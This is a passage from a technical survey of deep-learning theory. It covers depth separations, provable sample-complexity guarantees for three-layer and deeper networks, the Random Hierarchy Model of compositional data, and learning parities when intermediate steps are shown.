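The labels are +1 or −1, and the loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … if there is a polynomial p such that, for each f_n, some network in the class has a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n). Such a network only has to do slightly better than guessing.

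Suppose that three-layer ReLU networks cannot weakly approximate the targets, even with more than polynomially many units. Then gradient descent on a network of any depth, with polynomially many weights and standard random initial weights, barely changes the loss in any polynomial number of steps. The proof uses the derivative of the deep network's output with respect to a single weight. Near the initial weights, this derivative is a function of the input with a bounded slope, and a wide enough three-layer network can approximate any such function. If the target correlated noticeably with the derivative, the three-layer network would weakly approximate the target, which contradicts the assumption. The target therefore has almost no effect on the gradient.

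Malach and colleagues apply this to a function due to Matus Telgarsky, whose label alternates between +1 and −1 over 2^n equal intervals of one input coordinate. A layer can fold an interval in half, which doubles the number of alternations that later layers produce, so about n narrow layers can represent the pattern, but much shallower networks cannot. For n = 100, their bound gives a loss of at least 0.9999 for a ten-layer network with 100 units per layer. Gradient descent on a 100-layer network could in principle find the right weights, but it makes no visible progress.

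The theorem excludes only extremely steep functions, because it keeps the input dimension d fixed and lets the three-layer networks have a width exponential in d. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that the steepness itself makes these targets unlearnable. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, inputs spread evenly over a cube and exact gradients averaged over the whole distribution. It does not extend to SGD with very small batches, which can emulate any efficient learner. It also does not cover the function of Eldan and Shamir, because two-layer networks seem able to approximate that function weakly. Malach and colleagues left open whether deeper networks can learn it accurately.

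The same paper also proves that an efficient statistical query learner can do slightly better than guessing on a family of targets if and only if some kernel with polynomially many features can. Networks may still end up far more accurate than the kernel, but only if fixed features could already detect some part of the target.

Two-layer networks of polynomial size cannot even weakly approximate some targets that three-layer networks can represent. In one example, the input is two n-bit strings, and the label says whether the number of positions where both bits are 1 is even or odd, counting only positions in a hidden subset. A three-layer network can compute the ANDs in its first hidden layer and apply a zigzag function to their sum in its second. The two-layer limit applies when the subset contains a fixed fraction of the positions. But no efficient statistical query learner can learn this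 family of functions, one for each subset, whatever network it uses. Malach and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every sufficiently rich family that two-layer networks cannot weakly approximate.

### The first guarantees for three layers

In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved that wide three-layer ReLU networks can learn smaller three-layer networks with smooth activation functions. The targets can also be products of such networks' outputs. The inputs may follow any distribution on the unit sphere. If the labels contain errors, the learner still comes close to the best function in the class.

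The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the complexity of the target, but only logarithmically with the width of the trained network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measure complexity by adding up the Taylor coefficients of the target's activation functions, with more weight on higher powers. The result isn't useful for ReLU targets, because the complexity of a smooth function within ε of ReLU can be exponential in 1/ε.

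Training updates both hidden layers together and leaves the output weights at their random starting values. In the kernel limit, changes to the two hidden layers contribute separately to the output, but here they multiply each other, and the proof tracks their product. The algorithm is a modified SGD that adds Gaussian noise to the weights, gradually scales the network down, randomly flips the signs of hidden units and penalises unevenly distributed weights. Allen-Zhu and colleagues think the noise and sign flips are unnecessary in practice, but without the sign flips their bound on the number of examples grows with the network's width.

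The bound becomes large for composed functions because the complexity of the outer function depends on how large the inner function's output can get. If the inner function consists of two linear functions of d Gaussian inputs and the outer one is a polynomial of degree 10, the bound is on the order of d^10 examples, which is no better than treating the target as an arbitrary polynomial of that degree.

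Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, removed this cost for targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + α G(F(x)),

where F and G are smooth two-layer networks and α is small. Their learner is a three-layer residual network, which adds the output of the first hidden layer to that of the second before the final weighted sum. SGD trains both hidden layers at once and brings the mean squared error down to δ with about C_F²/δ² examples, for any input distribution and any δ above roughly α⁴. C_F measures the complexity of F alone. In the example with two linear functions, C_F² is about d, so the number of examples grows in proportion to d instead of d^10.

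A learner that finds F but not G(F) has an error of about α², so a network that reaches α⁴ has also learned most of the composed part. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for some simple input distributions, every kernel method has an error of at least α² on at least 99% of the targets in a class where F is linear and G has degree k. This holds even if the kernel method has N^(k/2) examples, where N is the number the network needs.

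The guarantee depends heavily on α. For α = 0.1, reaching an error of 10^(−4) multiplies the number of examples by 1/δ² = 10^8, and the method cannot guarantee a smaller error with any amount of data. The comparison also covers only kernels. When F is linear, H is a multi-index model, which two-layer networks can also learn efficiently under suitable conditions.

Allen-Zhu and Li motivate the form of H with results on CIFAR-10, where a residual network reaches 96% accuracy and the best kernel they cite reaches 85%. F might stand for what the kernel learns and αG(F) for the rest. They call this an analogy, and nobody has split the CIFAR-10 labels in this way.

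### A quadratic feature

Showing an advantage over two-layer networks requires a nonlinear intermediate quantity. Itay Safran and Jason Lee gave an early example in 2022, proving that gradient descent on a specially designed three-layer network learns whether the input's length exceeds a threshold, a function that no two-layer network of polynomial size can approximate well. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that this proof requires on the order of d^36 examples.

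The paper's own targets have the form g(xᵀAx), where A is a fixed symmetric matrix and g is an unknown function of one variable. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. A must distribute its weight over many directions, and g must have a bounded slope whose average is not zero.

The training has two stages:

1. Leave the random weights of the first hidden layer alone. Start the weights of the second hidden layer at zero and take a single large gradient step on them.
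2. Draw new random biases for the second hidden layer, and train only the output weights on a fresh set of examples.

Let h(x) be the outputs of the first hidden layer. Since the network starts at zero, the gradient step makes every weight vector in the second hidden layer proportional to the average of f*(x)h(x), where f* is the target. Up to a scaling factor, the input to each unit at a new point x′ is therefore

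φ(x′) = E[f*(x) K(x, x′)],

where K(x, x′) is the kernel of the random first layer. In other words, φ is a smoothed copy of the target.

On the sphere, this smoothing multiplies the degree-k part of the target by at most about d^(−k). The target is even, so after subtracting its mean, the lowest remaining degree is 2, and the higher degrees almost vanish. What remains is close to a multiple of xᵀAx, because xᵀAx sums many small contributions and so behaves like a Gaussian variable z. Other quadratic functions that are uncorrelated with xᵀAx are nearly independent of it, and therefore nearly uncorrelated with g(xᵀAx). The quadratic part of the target comes out as E[g′(z)] · xᵀAx, which explains the condition on the average slope. The output layer then only has to fit a function of one variable.

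This takes about d⁴ examples. In a 2025 revision, Nichani and colleagues lowered the figure to about d² for activation functions without constant or linear parts. When g is a polynomial, neither figure depends on its degree.

These results follow from a more general theorem that, roughly, the network learns any target close to a smooth one-dimensional function of the target's own smoothed copy φ. A kernel method has to fit every component of the target directly, and the number of samples it needs depends on the components with the smallest eigenvalues. For the three-layer network, that number depends on the large eigenvalues, provided that the rest of the target can be computed from the components with those eigenvalues.

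Nichani and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks cannot match this for one target, ReLU(xᵀAx) minus its mean, where half the eigenvalues of A are 1/√d and the other half are −1/√d. To reach the same accuracy, a two-layer network needs a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any polynomial in d. Gradient descent with stable steps would take more than polynomial time to produce weights that large.

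This separation holds for trained networks, but only in very high dimensions. The upper bound on the three-layer network's error contains a term of order d^(−1/6), which more data cannot reduce. Even when the input has a million dimensions, d^(−1/6) is 0.1, while the variance of the target is only about 0.68.

### Recovering p, then fitting g

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) extends the idea to targets g(p(x)), where x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, p is a polynomial of degree k and g is a polynomial of degree q. When k = 1, this is a single-index model. The network learns these targets from about d^k examples, the same number it would need to learn p from direct measurements of p. A kernel method needs about d^(kq), because it treats g(p(x)) as a general polynomial of degree kq.

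The network's first hidden layer has fixed random weights and polynomial activation functions of degree k. A weighted sum of its units gives a single number u(x), which is therefore a polynomial of degree k. The network outputs u(x) plus a combination of ReLU units that take only u(x) as input. The output weights of these ReLU units start at zero, so at first the network computes u(x). In the first stage, gradient descent trains the weights that form u(x) for many steps, and u(x) ends up as the degree-k polynomial that best fits the labels. In the second stage, u(x) stays fixed, and gradient descent fits the output weights of the ReLU units on fresh data.

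For example, take d = 100, g(z) = z³ and

p(x) = (1/√200) Σ_i ±(x_i² − 1).

The target p³ has degree 6 and equals (p³ − 3p) + 3p. Because p is a sum of 100 small independent terms, it is approximately a standard Gaussian. Just as z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z when z is a standard Gaussian, p³ − 3p is almost uncorrelated with every quadratic function of x. The best quadratic fit to the labels is therefore about 3p. The first stage recovers p up to a factor of 3, even though the network is never given p itself, and the second stage learns the cubic that turns 3p into p³.

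Ignoring constants, this takes about 100² = 10^4 examples, while a kernel needs about 100^6 = 10^12. The number of coefficients also differs greatly, with about 1.6 billion terms of degree 6 and about 5,000 of degree 2. The second stage needs very few additional examples, since g has only one input. Each stage on its own is a kernel method, but the two together are not, because the second stage uses features learned from the data.

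The actual guarantee is weaker than these round numbers. The theorem requires d^(k+3α) examples to bring the squared error down to about d^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. In the example, a squared error of 0.1 corresponds to α = 1/2 and therefore to 100^3.5 = 10^7 examples before logarithmic factors, which is still far fewer than 10^12.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments with p of degree 3, g the cubing function and up to 40 inputs. They trained all the layers together with Adam, a common variant of SGD. The test error fell to nearly zero at roughly d³ examples, or 64,000 for d = 40, and u(x) became almost perfectly correlated with p. A kernel learning the whole degree-9 polynomial would need on the order of 40^9 examples, or about 3 × 10^14. Since training the layers together worked, the separate stages seem to be a convenience for the proof in this case.

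### Training the first layer too

Nichani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues never train the first hidden layer, so their networks cannot benefit when only some directions of the input matter. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi and colleagues analyse training of all three layers on targets that get narrower in steps. Their single-index Gaussian hierarchical targets, or SIGHT, work as follows:

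1. Project the d inputs onto d^ε hidden directions, where ε is between 0 and 1.
2. Apply a polynomial of degree k to each projection and combine the results into a single number h.
3. Output g(h).

Multi-index targets, or MIGHT, have several such numbers and output a function of all of them.

Suppose d = 10,000 and ε = 1/2, so there are 100 hidden directions, and let k = 3 and g = tanh. According to Dandi and colleagues, the first hidden layer needs about d^(1+ε) = 10^6 examples to find the directions. Recovering h from those directions takes about (d^ε)^k = 100³ = 10^6 examples, and fitting g takes very few. The layers reduce the problem's dimension from 10,000 to 100 to 1.

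A two-layer network can also find the 100 directions from about 10^6 examples, but it then has to fit the target as a polynomial in 100 variables. With that many examples it gets only a cubic approximation, and by the paper's estimate the next useful terms have degree 6 and take 100^6 = 10^12 examples. A kernel method needs about 10^8 examples to beat guessing and 10^12 for the cubic approximation. The figures for two-layer networks come from a heuristic count of parameters, not a proof that no two-layer network can do better.

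The theorem for three layers covers only SIGHT targets and a special training schedule. The algorithm trains the first hidden layer for a few steps on independent batches and rescales each unit's weights to length 1. It then starts the second hidden layer afresh and trains it with a single large step. Finally, it fits the output layer with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

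In the large step, the algorithm preconditions the gradient by multiplying it by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Dandi and colleagues compare this to Adam. Without preconditioning, the second step would take about d^(2kε) examples instead of d^(kε). In the example, that is 10^12 instead of 10^6, which would cancel the entire advantage over the two-layer estimate.

The theorem also requires g to have a linear part but no Hermite components of degrees 2 to k. The function tanh has a component of degree 3, so the theorem does not strictly cover the example above. Dandi and colleagues regard this condition as a technicality of the proof, and their simulations support this view. They trained three-layer networks on a similar tanh target, using plain gradient descent on one layer after another, and reached a lower error than the best they predict for any two-layer network with the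 same amount of data. They report the same mechanism when backpropagation trains all layers together.

They also give targets on which the method should fail, such as the sign of h₁h₂h₃ for three hidden numbers. This parity of nonlinear features has no simple part that training could learn first. They expect reusing batches to help with some of these targets, as it does in two-layer networks.

### Small weights instead of few units

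Counting units is not a useful way to compare networks when the width is unlimited and only the size of the weights matters. Parkinson and colleagues therefore asked what a third layer adds when the goal is a good fit with a small sum of squared weights. They already knew that a two-layer network needs unboundedly large weights to represent a function whose graph is a pyramid on a flat floor, while a three-layer network does not. But that result concerns exact representation over the whole space, so it gives little information about how well either network approximates a function on a bounded region or learns it from data.

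Daniely's functions of u·v provably separate the two depths in this setting as well. A three-layer learner with a suitable limit on the training error needs only polynomially many examples, while a two-layer learner needs exponentially many to reach even a constant error, whatever its width and however it balances fit against weight size. There is no separation in the other direction, because small-norm three-layer networks can learn from polynomially many examples any target that small-norm two-layer networks can.

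A narrow two-layer network can approximate any two-layer network with small weights, by the random sampling argument behind Barron's theorem. No narrow two-layer network can approximate Daniely's functions, so any two-layer network that does must have exponentially large weights. But a different two-layer network, with much smaller weights, can fit a moderate number of training examples exactly. The two-layer learner prefers this network, which predicts badly on new inputs. The three-layer learner avoids this problem because it needs only small weights for the true function.

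This extends the function-space account of two-layer networks to three layers, but the theorem assumes an ideal learner that finds the best trade-off between fit and weight size. Gradient descent may not find it, and in an example from Allen-Zhu and Li it apparently doesn't. They built a two-layer network by hand for degree-6 polynomials that involve only 6 of the 40 inputs. SGD with 5,000 examples couldn't find a solution with comparably small weights, even after an extensive search over network sizes, learning rates and weight decay.

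### How close the proofs come to ordinary training

The table lists the training behind each guarantee. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Inputs | Training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Any distribution | Both hidden layers together, modified SGD | Polynomial in the target's complexity |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Any distribution | Both hidden layers together, SGD | C_F²/δ² for error δ above α⁴ |
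| Nichani and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | One step on the second hidden layer, then the output layer | d⁴, or d² for some activation functions |
| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian | The weights that form u(x), then the output layer | d^k |
| Dandi and colleagues | Gaussian | Each layer in turn, with one preconditioned step on the second | d^(1+ε) or d^(kε), whichever is larger |

Layerwise training is probably the least worrying simplification, since simulations by Wang and colleagues and by Dandi and colleagues show similar behaviour when all layers train together. Results for layerwise training can even understate what networks learn. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, the first hidden layer initially learns F with an error of about α. If that layer stopped training there, the second layer might be unable to correct the error, so their proof relies on both layers continuing to train.

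The choice of targets is a bigger limitation. The last three results assume that the intermediate quantity behaves like a Gaussian variable and that the outer function's average slope is not zero. If g(z) = z² − 1 in the example with 100 inputs, the average slope is zero and the quadratic fit no longer recovers p, so a network trained in the two stages would fail at the first, even though this g is simpler than a cube. The network of Wang and colleagues also has a bottleneck one number wide, which suits a target with exactly one hidden feature.

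There is also less proof than one might expect that two layers would do worse. The factor of 10^8 between 10^4 and 10^12 examples is an advantage over kernels, not over two-layer networks. For polynomial g, Nichani and colleagues only conjecture that the exponent in the number of examples two-layer networks need grows with the degree of g. Existing guarantees for two layers don't apply because xᵀAx depends on too many directions, but this doesn't prove that two-layer networks need more examples.

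None of these guarantees identifies a hidden feature in real data. The general theorem of Nichani and colleagues offers one way to look for such a feature, because it assumes little about the inputs beyond a mean of zero and limited tails. They suggest, as future work, computing the smoothed copy φ of the labels for a dataset such as CIFAR-10 and checking whether the labels are close to a simple function of φ.

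## Deeper networks and hierarchical data

Ordinary training changes every layer of a network at every step, which is the main reason proofs rarely go past three layers. In a ten-layer network, for example, the fifth layer's inputs are the outputs of the fourth, so their distribution keeps shifting while the lower layers are learning. The fifth layer's gradient passes back through the five layers above it, which start out random and scramble the information about the label. A proof has to account for all these changes together over thousands of steps.

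Most three-layer proofs avoid this by training one layer at a time on inputs with a simple known distribution. The outputs of a trained layer have no such simple distribution, so one can't just repeat the calculation for the next layer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) point out in *Backward Feature Correction* that depth is a serious obstacle even in linear networks, where the layers multiply out to a single linear function. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that most results for deeper networks either concern what the networks can represent or deal with linear networks or infinite-width limits such as the kernel regime. The few exceptions often rely on heavily modified algorithms or give the learner the intermediate results.

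Layerwise training is possible at any depth, but errors can accumulate. If each layer tripled the error in its inputs, ten layers would multiply it by about 59,000.

### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li found a way for joint training to repair such mistakes. They illustrate it with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

and a network whose units square their inputs. The lower part of the network can produce polynomials of degree 4, and the upper part can square these to reach degree 8. Ideally, the lower part would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and the upper part would reuse it.

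If the lower part trains alone, however, training pushes it toward the best degree-4 fit to the whole target. The last term, when expanded, contains 0.1x₃⁴ and 0.2x₁⁴x₃². A degree-4 polynomial can match the first of these and roughly approximate the second. The lower part might therefore learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which gives it the hidden feature x₁² + 0.32x₃² instead of x₁². Layerwise training never corrects this error, so the upper layers have to build on it.

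When all layers train together, the upper layers gradually fit the degree-8 term. The part they fit no longer contributes to the error, so including x₃² in the lower layers' feature helps less, and that feature moves back towards x₁². The better feature in turn helps the upper layers. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

Their theorem covers targets built from L layers of squaring units, which are polynomials of degree 2^L. The inputs can be Gaussian or follow certain mixtures of Gaussians. The layers must narrow quickly, and each must contribute much less to the output than the one below it. A variant of SGD then learns the target to any error ε with time and data polynomial in d and 1/ε. Kernel methods need time or data that grows as d to a power proportional to 2^L, even to reach a modest error.

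The theorem also bounds the error in the features. Suppose three successive layers contribute to the output with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After the first layer has trained alone, the squared error in its features is on the order of 0.1² = 0.01. Once the second layer has trained too, this error falls to about 0.01² = 0.0001.

Some of the conditions are far from practice. L has to grow more slowly than log log d, which is only 2.6 when d is a million. The algorithm keeps a wide and a narrow version of each layer's weights, with penalties that tie the two together, and it may have to search for how much each layer should contribute. Allen-Zhu and Li know of no other simple algorithm that learns these targets in polynomial time. They doubt that layerwise training can do so, but they don't prove that it can't.

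They also looked for the effect in ordinary image networks. In one experiment, they trained only the first layer of an AlexNet for 80 epochs, until its filters stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers for another 120 epochs, the first layer's filters began to improve again. In other experiments, they trained standard deep networks one layer at a time. From the second hidden layer onwards, this gave lower accuracy than training the layers jointly, and in moderately wide networks, accuracy stopped improving after the third layer. These results fit the theory, although joint training could have other advantages.

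### The Random Hierarchy Model

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the target is hierarchical but the inputs have no comparable structure. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, put the hierarchy into the data by generating each input from its label. Their Random Hierarchy Model works as follows:

1. There are n_c class labels and, below them, L levels of symbols. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols.
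2. Each label has m rules, and each rule replaces the label with s symbols from the highest level. In the same way, every symbol above the lowest level has m rules that replace it with s symbols from the level below.
3. A random draw fixes all the rules in advance. No group of s symbols may come from two different parents, which requires mv ≤ v^s (and mn_c ≤ v^s for the labels).
4. To generate an example, pick a label at random and apply one of its rules, also at random. Do the same for each resulting symbol until only lowest-level symbols remain.

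The input is a string of d = s^L symbols, and the task is to recover the label. In a picture, a label might expand into a face, a body and a background, and the face into eyes, nose and mouth. Each parent can expand into any of m interchangeable groups, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms.

Suppose there are 10 classes, 10 symbols at each level and m = 10 rules per symbol, with s = 2 and L = 3. A label turns into 2 symbols, then 4, then 8. Generating a string takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of a rule, with 10 options each, so every class contains 10^7 strings and there are 10^8 in total. The 10 symbols with 10 rules each use up all 100 possible pairs, so every string of 8 symbols occurs and has exactly one label.

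Several popular explanations of why learning succeeds do not apply to this example. The inputs fill the whole space of strings instead of a low-dimensional part of it. The label depends on all eight symbols, and changing one symbol often changes the label, so the target isn't smooth. Yet Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn such tasks from about n_c·m^L examples. Here that is 10 × 10^3 = 10^4 examples, or one in ten thousand of the possible strings.

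The gap widens quickly with more levels. The table keeps the other numbers the same and omits constant factors in the last column.

| Levels | Input length | Possible strings | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10^4 | 10^3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10^8 | 10^4 |
| 4 | 16 | 10^16 | 10^5 |
| 6 | 64 | 10^64 | 10^7 |

With m and s fixed, the number of examples needed grows with the input length d as a power law, d^(ln m/ln s), while the number of possible strings grows exponentially in d.

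### How labels reveal synonyms

A learner that knew which pairs were synonyms could replace each pair with a single symbol for its group. In the example, this would shorten the input from 8 symbols to 4, and two more rounds would give the label. The learner never sees the hidden symbols, but it can infer the groups from the labels.

Suppose we count how often each class occurs among the examples that begin with a particular pair. The pair is related to the class only through the pair's parent in the tree, so two synonyms have the same class frequencies, apart from sampling noise. Pairs with different parents usually have different frequencies, because the rules are random.

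Cagnetta and colleagues work out the number of examples by comparing these differences with the noise. In the example, there are m^L = 1,000 ways to choose the three rules that lead from a given class to the first pair. These are spread over 100 possible pairs, so about 10 lead to each pair. The random choice of rules makes this number vary by about √10 ≈ 3.2, or 32%. A class that makes up 10% of all examples therefore typically makes up 7% to 13% of those with a particular first pair.

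With P training examples, about P/1,000 have a given class and a given first pair, and this count fluctuates by roughly its square root. The relative noise falls to 32% when the count reaches 10, at P = 10,000. In general, the two effects balance when

P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v),

so P = n_c·m^L, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

Gradient descent can pick up this signal in a single step. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only the first pair, with a separate input for every possible pair. The first step changes each hidden unit's response to a pair by a randomly weighted sum of the pair's class counts, measured relative to their average. Synonyms have the same expected counts, so with enough data every unit responds to them identically. An explicit clustering method could group synonyms using only √n_c·m^L data points (about 3,200 in the example) by comparing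 the frequencies of all the classes at once. Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can do as well.

### Deep and shallow networks on the model

In the experiments, the test error of convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy dropped sharply at around n_c·m^L examples. Fully connected networks with enough layers behaved similarly. Two-layer networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings to do clearly better than guessing. Deep networks in the kernel regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree, so depth helps only if the hidden layers learn features.

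Cagnetta and colleagues tested what the deep networks had learned by swapping pairs for their synonyms and measuring how much each layer's output changed. The swaps stopped affecting the upper layers at about the same training set size at which the test error fell. The lowest-level synonyms became interchangeable from the second layer onwards, the next level's from the third, and so on.

When the rules instead made every pair equally common in every class, at every level, deep networks stayed close to chance, particularly with more than two symbols per level, even after training on over 90% of all strings. With two classes, two symbols and two rules, this version of the task is the parity problem. A hierarchical task is therefore learnable only if its low-level parts also correlate with the label, just as gradient descent on a product of bits needs a lower-order term to get started.

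### A proof for any number of levels

The estimate of n_c·m^L examples came from experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn the model from about m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. The proof doesn't require random rules. Each symbol must have m equally likely rules, all labels must be equally likely, and two parents may not share an expansion. The proof also needs two further conditions:

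- Every permitted group of s symbols occurs reasonably often in the first position at its level.
- Two groups that are not synonyms give noticeably different label probabilities. For groups at the lowest level, the difference must be at least about m^(−L/2).

Ren and colleagues checked that both conditions hold with high probability for suitably random rules when m, v and s grow like log d. Detecting a difference of m^(−L/2) above sampling noise takes about m^L examples, which explains how many examples learning requires.

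The learner is a convolutional network with L layers, each of which reads its input in blocks of s symbols. Within a layer, a fixed set of random waves (sines and cosines) transforms each block, and a trainable matrix W then turns the result into a list of numbers, one for each label. Training goes from the lowest layer to the highest:

1. Draw fresh examples and pass them through the layers that have already trained.
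2. Train W by gradient descent to predict the label from the first block alone, using squared loss and weight decay.
3. Apply the same W to all the blocks, rescale each list so that it adds up to 1, and pass the lists to the next layer.

Each stage is an ordinary linear regression problem, so it has no bad local minima. The best prediction of the label from a single block is the list of label probabilities given that block. Synonyms have the same list, so the list can stand in for their hidden parent symbol. The next layer only has to tell different symbols apart, so it can use these lists even though the network never recovers the symbols.

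The proof can chain the layers only if small errors in these lists don't grow. The random waves map nearby lists to similar vectors and lists further apart to almost perpendicular ones. The similarity falls off like exp(−r²/2σ²) at distance r, where σ sets the scale. Small errors within a group of synonyms therefore have little effect, while different groups stay well separated, so the accuracy one layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy the next one needs. The lowest layer needs the most examples because its blocks are furthest from the label. Each layer above it needs about m times fewer than the one below it.

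Ren and colleagues conclude more generally from the proof that layerwise training can work if the label correlates with the low-level parts, if fitting those parts does not also absorb some of the higher-level structure, and if a good fit reveals features that the next layer can use. Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomial violates the second condition because the lower layer's features absorb some of x₃². In the Random Hierarchy Model, a block carries no information about the label beyond what its parent symbol carries, so this problem does not arise and backward correction is unnecessary.

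The theorem uses only inputs and labels, unlike proofs in which the learner also sees the correct intermediate results. But it leaves out much of ordinary training:

- The layers never train together.
- Each layer's nonlinear part stays random and fixed.
- The network has to know s and the shape of the tree in advance.
- Below the top layer, training uses only the first block and discards the rest of the input.

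The bound is also loose for small problems. It includes a factor of v²m²sL, which is 60,000 in the example with 10^8 strings, so even before constants and logarithms it gives 6 × 10^7 examples instead of 10^4. Ren and colleagues prove only that deep networks succeed, so the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

### Learning without labels

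Learning takes m^L examples because the learner uses the label at the top of the tree to learn rules at the bottom. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, explain that each unknown rule between a group of symbols and the quantity the learner predicts multiplies the number of examples by about m. If the learner instead predicts missing symbols in unlabelled strings, it needs few examples for the lowest level, but the problem remains at higher levels, which are further and further from the visible symbols. The total is about v·m^(L+1) examples.

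The number of examples needed stops growing with depth if the network predicts its own inferred symbols. It groups the visible symbols, replaces them with the group names, and then predicts the names in one group from those in a neighbouring group. At every level, only three rules separate the two, so about v·m³ examples are enough for any L, up to logarithmic factors. With v = 10, m = 5, s = 2 and L = 6, that is 1,250 examples, compared with about 780,000 for predicting missing symbols and 156,000 for learning from labels with ten classes.

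Korchinski and colleagues proved this for an algorithm that clusters groups level by level, assuming that the rules are balanced and that different symbols can be told apart by their contexts. In experiments, a neural network with the same level-by-level design matched the m³ scaling. So did data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts of the input.

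The method relies on some strings being impossible. In the example with m = 10, all 10^8 strings are equally likely, so unlabelled data contain no information about the rules. Even when the method works, labels are still needed to match the highest-level groups to classes.

### How realistic the model is

Random rules stand in for rules that nobody designed to hide the correlations. Ren and colleagues' theorem supports this reading, because it replaces randomness with a condition on the correlations. The fixed tree is a more serious simplification. In the basic model, the first two symbols always belong together, whereas a reader of English has to work out which words form a phrase.

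*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol expand into two or three others. With three levels, a string can have from 8 to 27 symbols, and a learner no longer knows where each group begins. The grouping can also be ambiguous, since the string abc might come from one symbol, or ab might come from one symbol and c might begin the expansion of the next. If 30% of all pairs are valid expansions, about 30% of the valid triples begin with one. In English, the opening words "the complex houses" are similarly ambiguous, because "houses" can be a noun or a verb.

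Their algorithm measures how pairs and triples of adjacent symbols correlate with the label, infers which ones share a parent, and applies the inferred rules to every stretch of the string before moving up a level. The number of examples it needs is a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and grows only polynomially with the typical length of the string. Convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, needed as many examples as this analysis predicts. Parley and colleagues conjecture that the networks use the same mechanism.

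Correlations can resolve local ambiguities of this kind. But with too many rules, a whole string can fit several labels, and even a perfect parser cannot determine which one is correct. The trees also remain more regular than those of real sentences, since every branch has the same number of levels.

Another unrealistic feature is that all the rules are equally common. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives the rules at one level such a distribution, with the k-th most common rule having probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A lowest-level rule with probability f then takes about v·m^(L−1)/f examples to learn. In the example with 10^8 strings and a = 1, the most common rule has probability 0.65 and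 takes about 1,550 examples, while the rarest has probability 0.0065 and takes about 155,000. If the rules were equally common, each would take 10,000.

The test error then falls gradually instead of dropping sharply. When there are many rules, the error eventually decreases as P^(−a/(1+a)), so for a = 1, halving it takes four times as many examples. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before this decline begins. Experiments with convolutional networks matched the predicted curves.

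When the network instead predicts the next symbol, the loss follows a power law even if all rules are equally common, because the network learns the levels above the last symbol one after another. Uneven rule frequencies change the details of the curve but not its exponent, which depends on the hierarchy. The exponents measured for language models may therefore come from the hierarchical structure of text rather than from word frequencies.

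Evidence that real data have such a hierarchy is less direct. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues estimated that learning CIFAR-10 takes between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 rules per symbol. Modern networks need a comparable number, but the researchers chose these assumptions because they seemed reasonable and did not measure the values. Favero tested the theory on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. If the data are hierarchical, the theory predicts an abrupt change in behaviour, called a phase transition, during this process, and he reports finding it for both images and text. This supports a hierarchy of some kind, but it doesn't show that the labels people give to photographs sit at the top of it, as the estimate for CIFAR-10 assumes.

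Networks may also fail to learn a hierarchy that is present in the data. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart cite studies in which a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule fitted the training data equally well. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, consistently learned the grammar rather than the simpler rule.

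## Data that contain the intermediate steps

The hardness results for pseudorandom functions and parities assume that the learner sees only inputs and final answers, but training data often contain intermediate steps too. A worked solution in a textbook, for example, gives the partial results, and a language model that trains on it has to predict every line. If the partial results are detailed enough, a model can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including functions that no efficient algorithm could learn from the answers alone.

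### Parity, two bits at a time

One example of a parity is the product of 32 bits chosen from 64 input bits, each written as −1 or +1. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose the 32 bits, and the gradient is almost the same for all of them. The intermediate steps can be included in the data if each example also lists the products of 16 pairs of relevant bits, then the products of pairs of those products, and so on up to the answer, which makes 31 entries in total.

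Each entry is the product of two numbers that appear earlier in the example, and the learner has to find which two from at most 4,371 pairs. The right pair matches the entry every time and a wrong pair only half the time, so about 24 examples are enough to find the right pair for all 31 entries with 99% confidence. The intermediate entries also help gradient descent, because the gradient varies far more between 4,371 candidates than between 10^18. A running product that takes in one more relevant bit at each step would work equally well.

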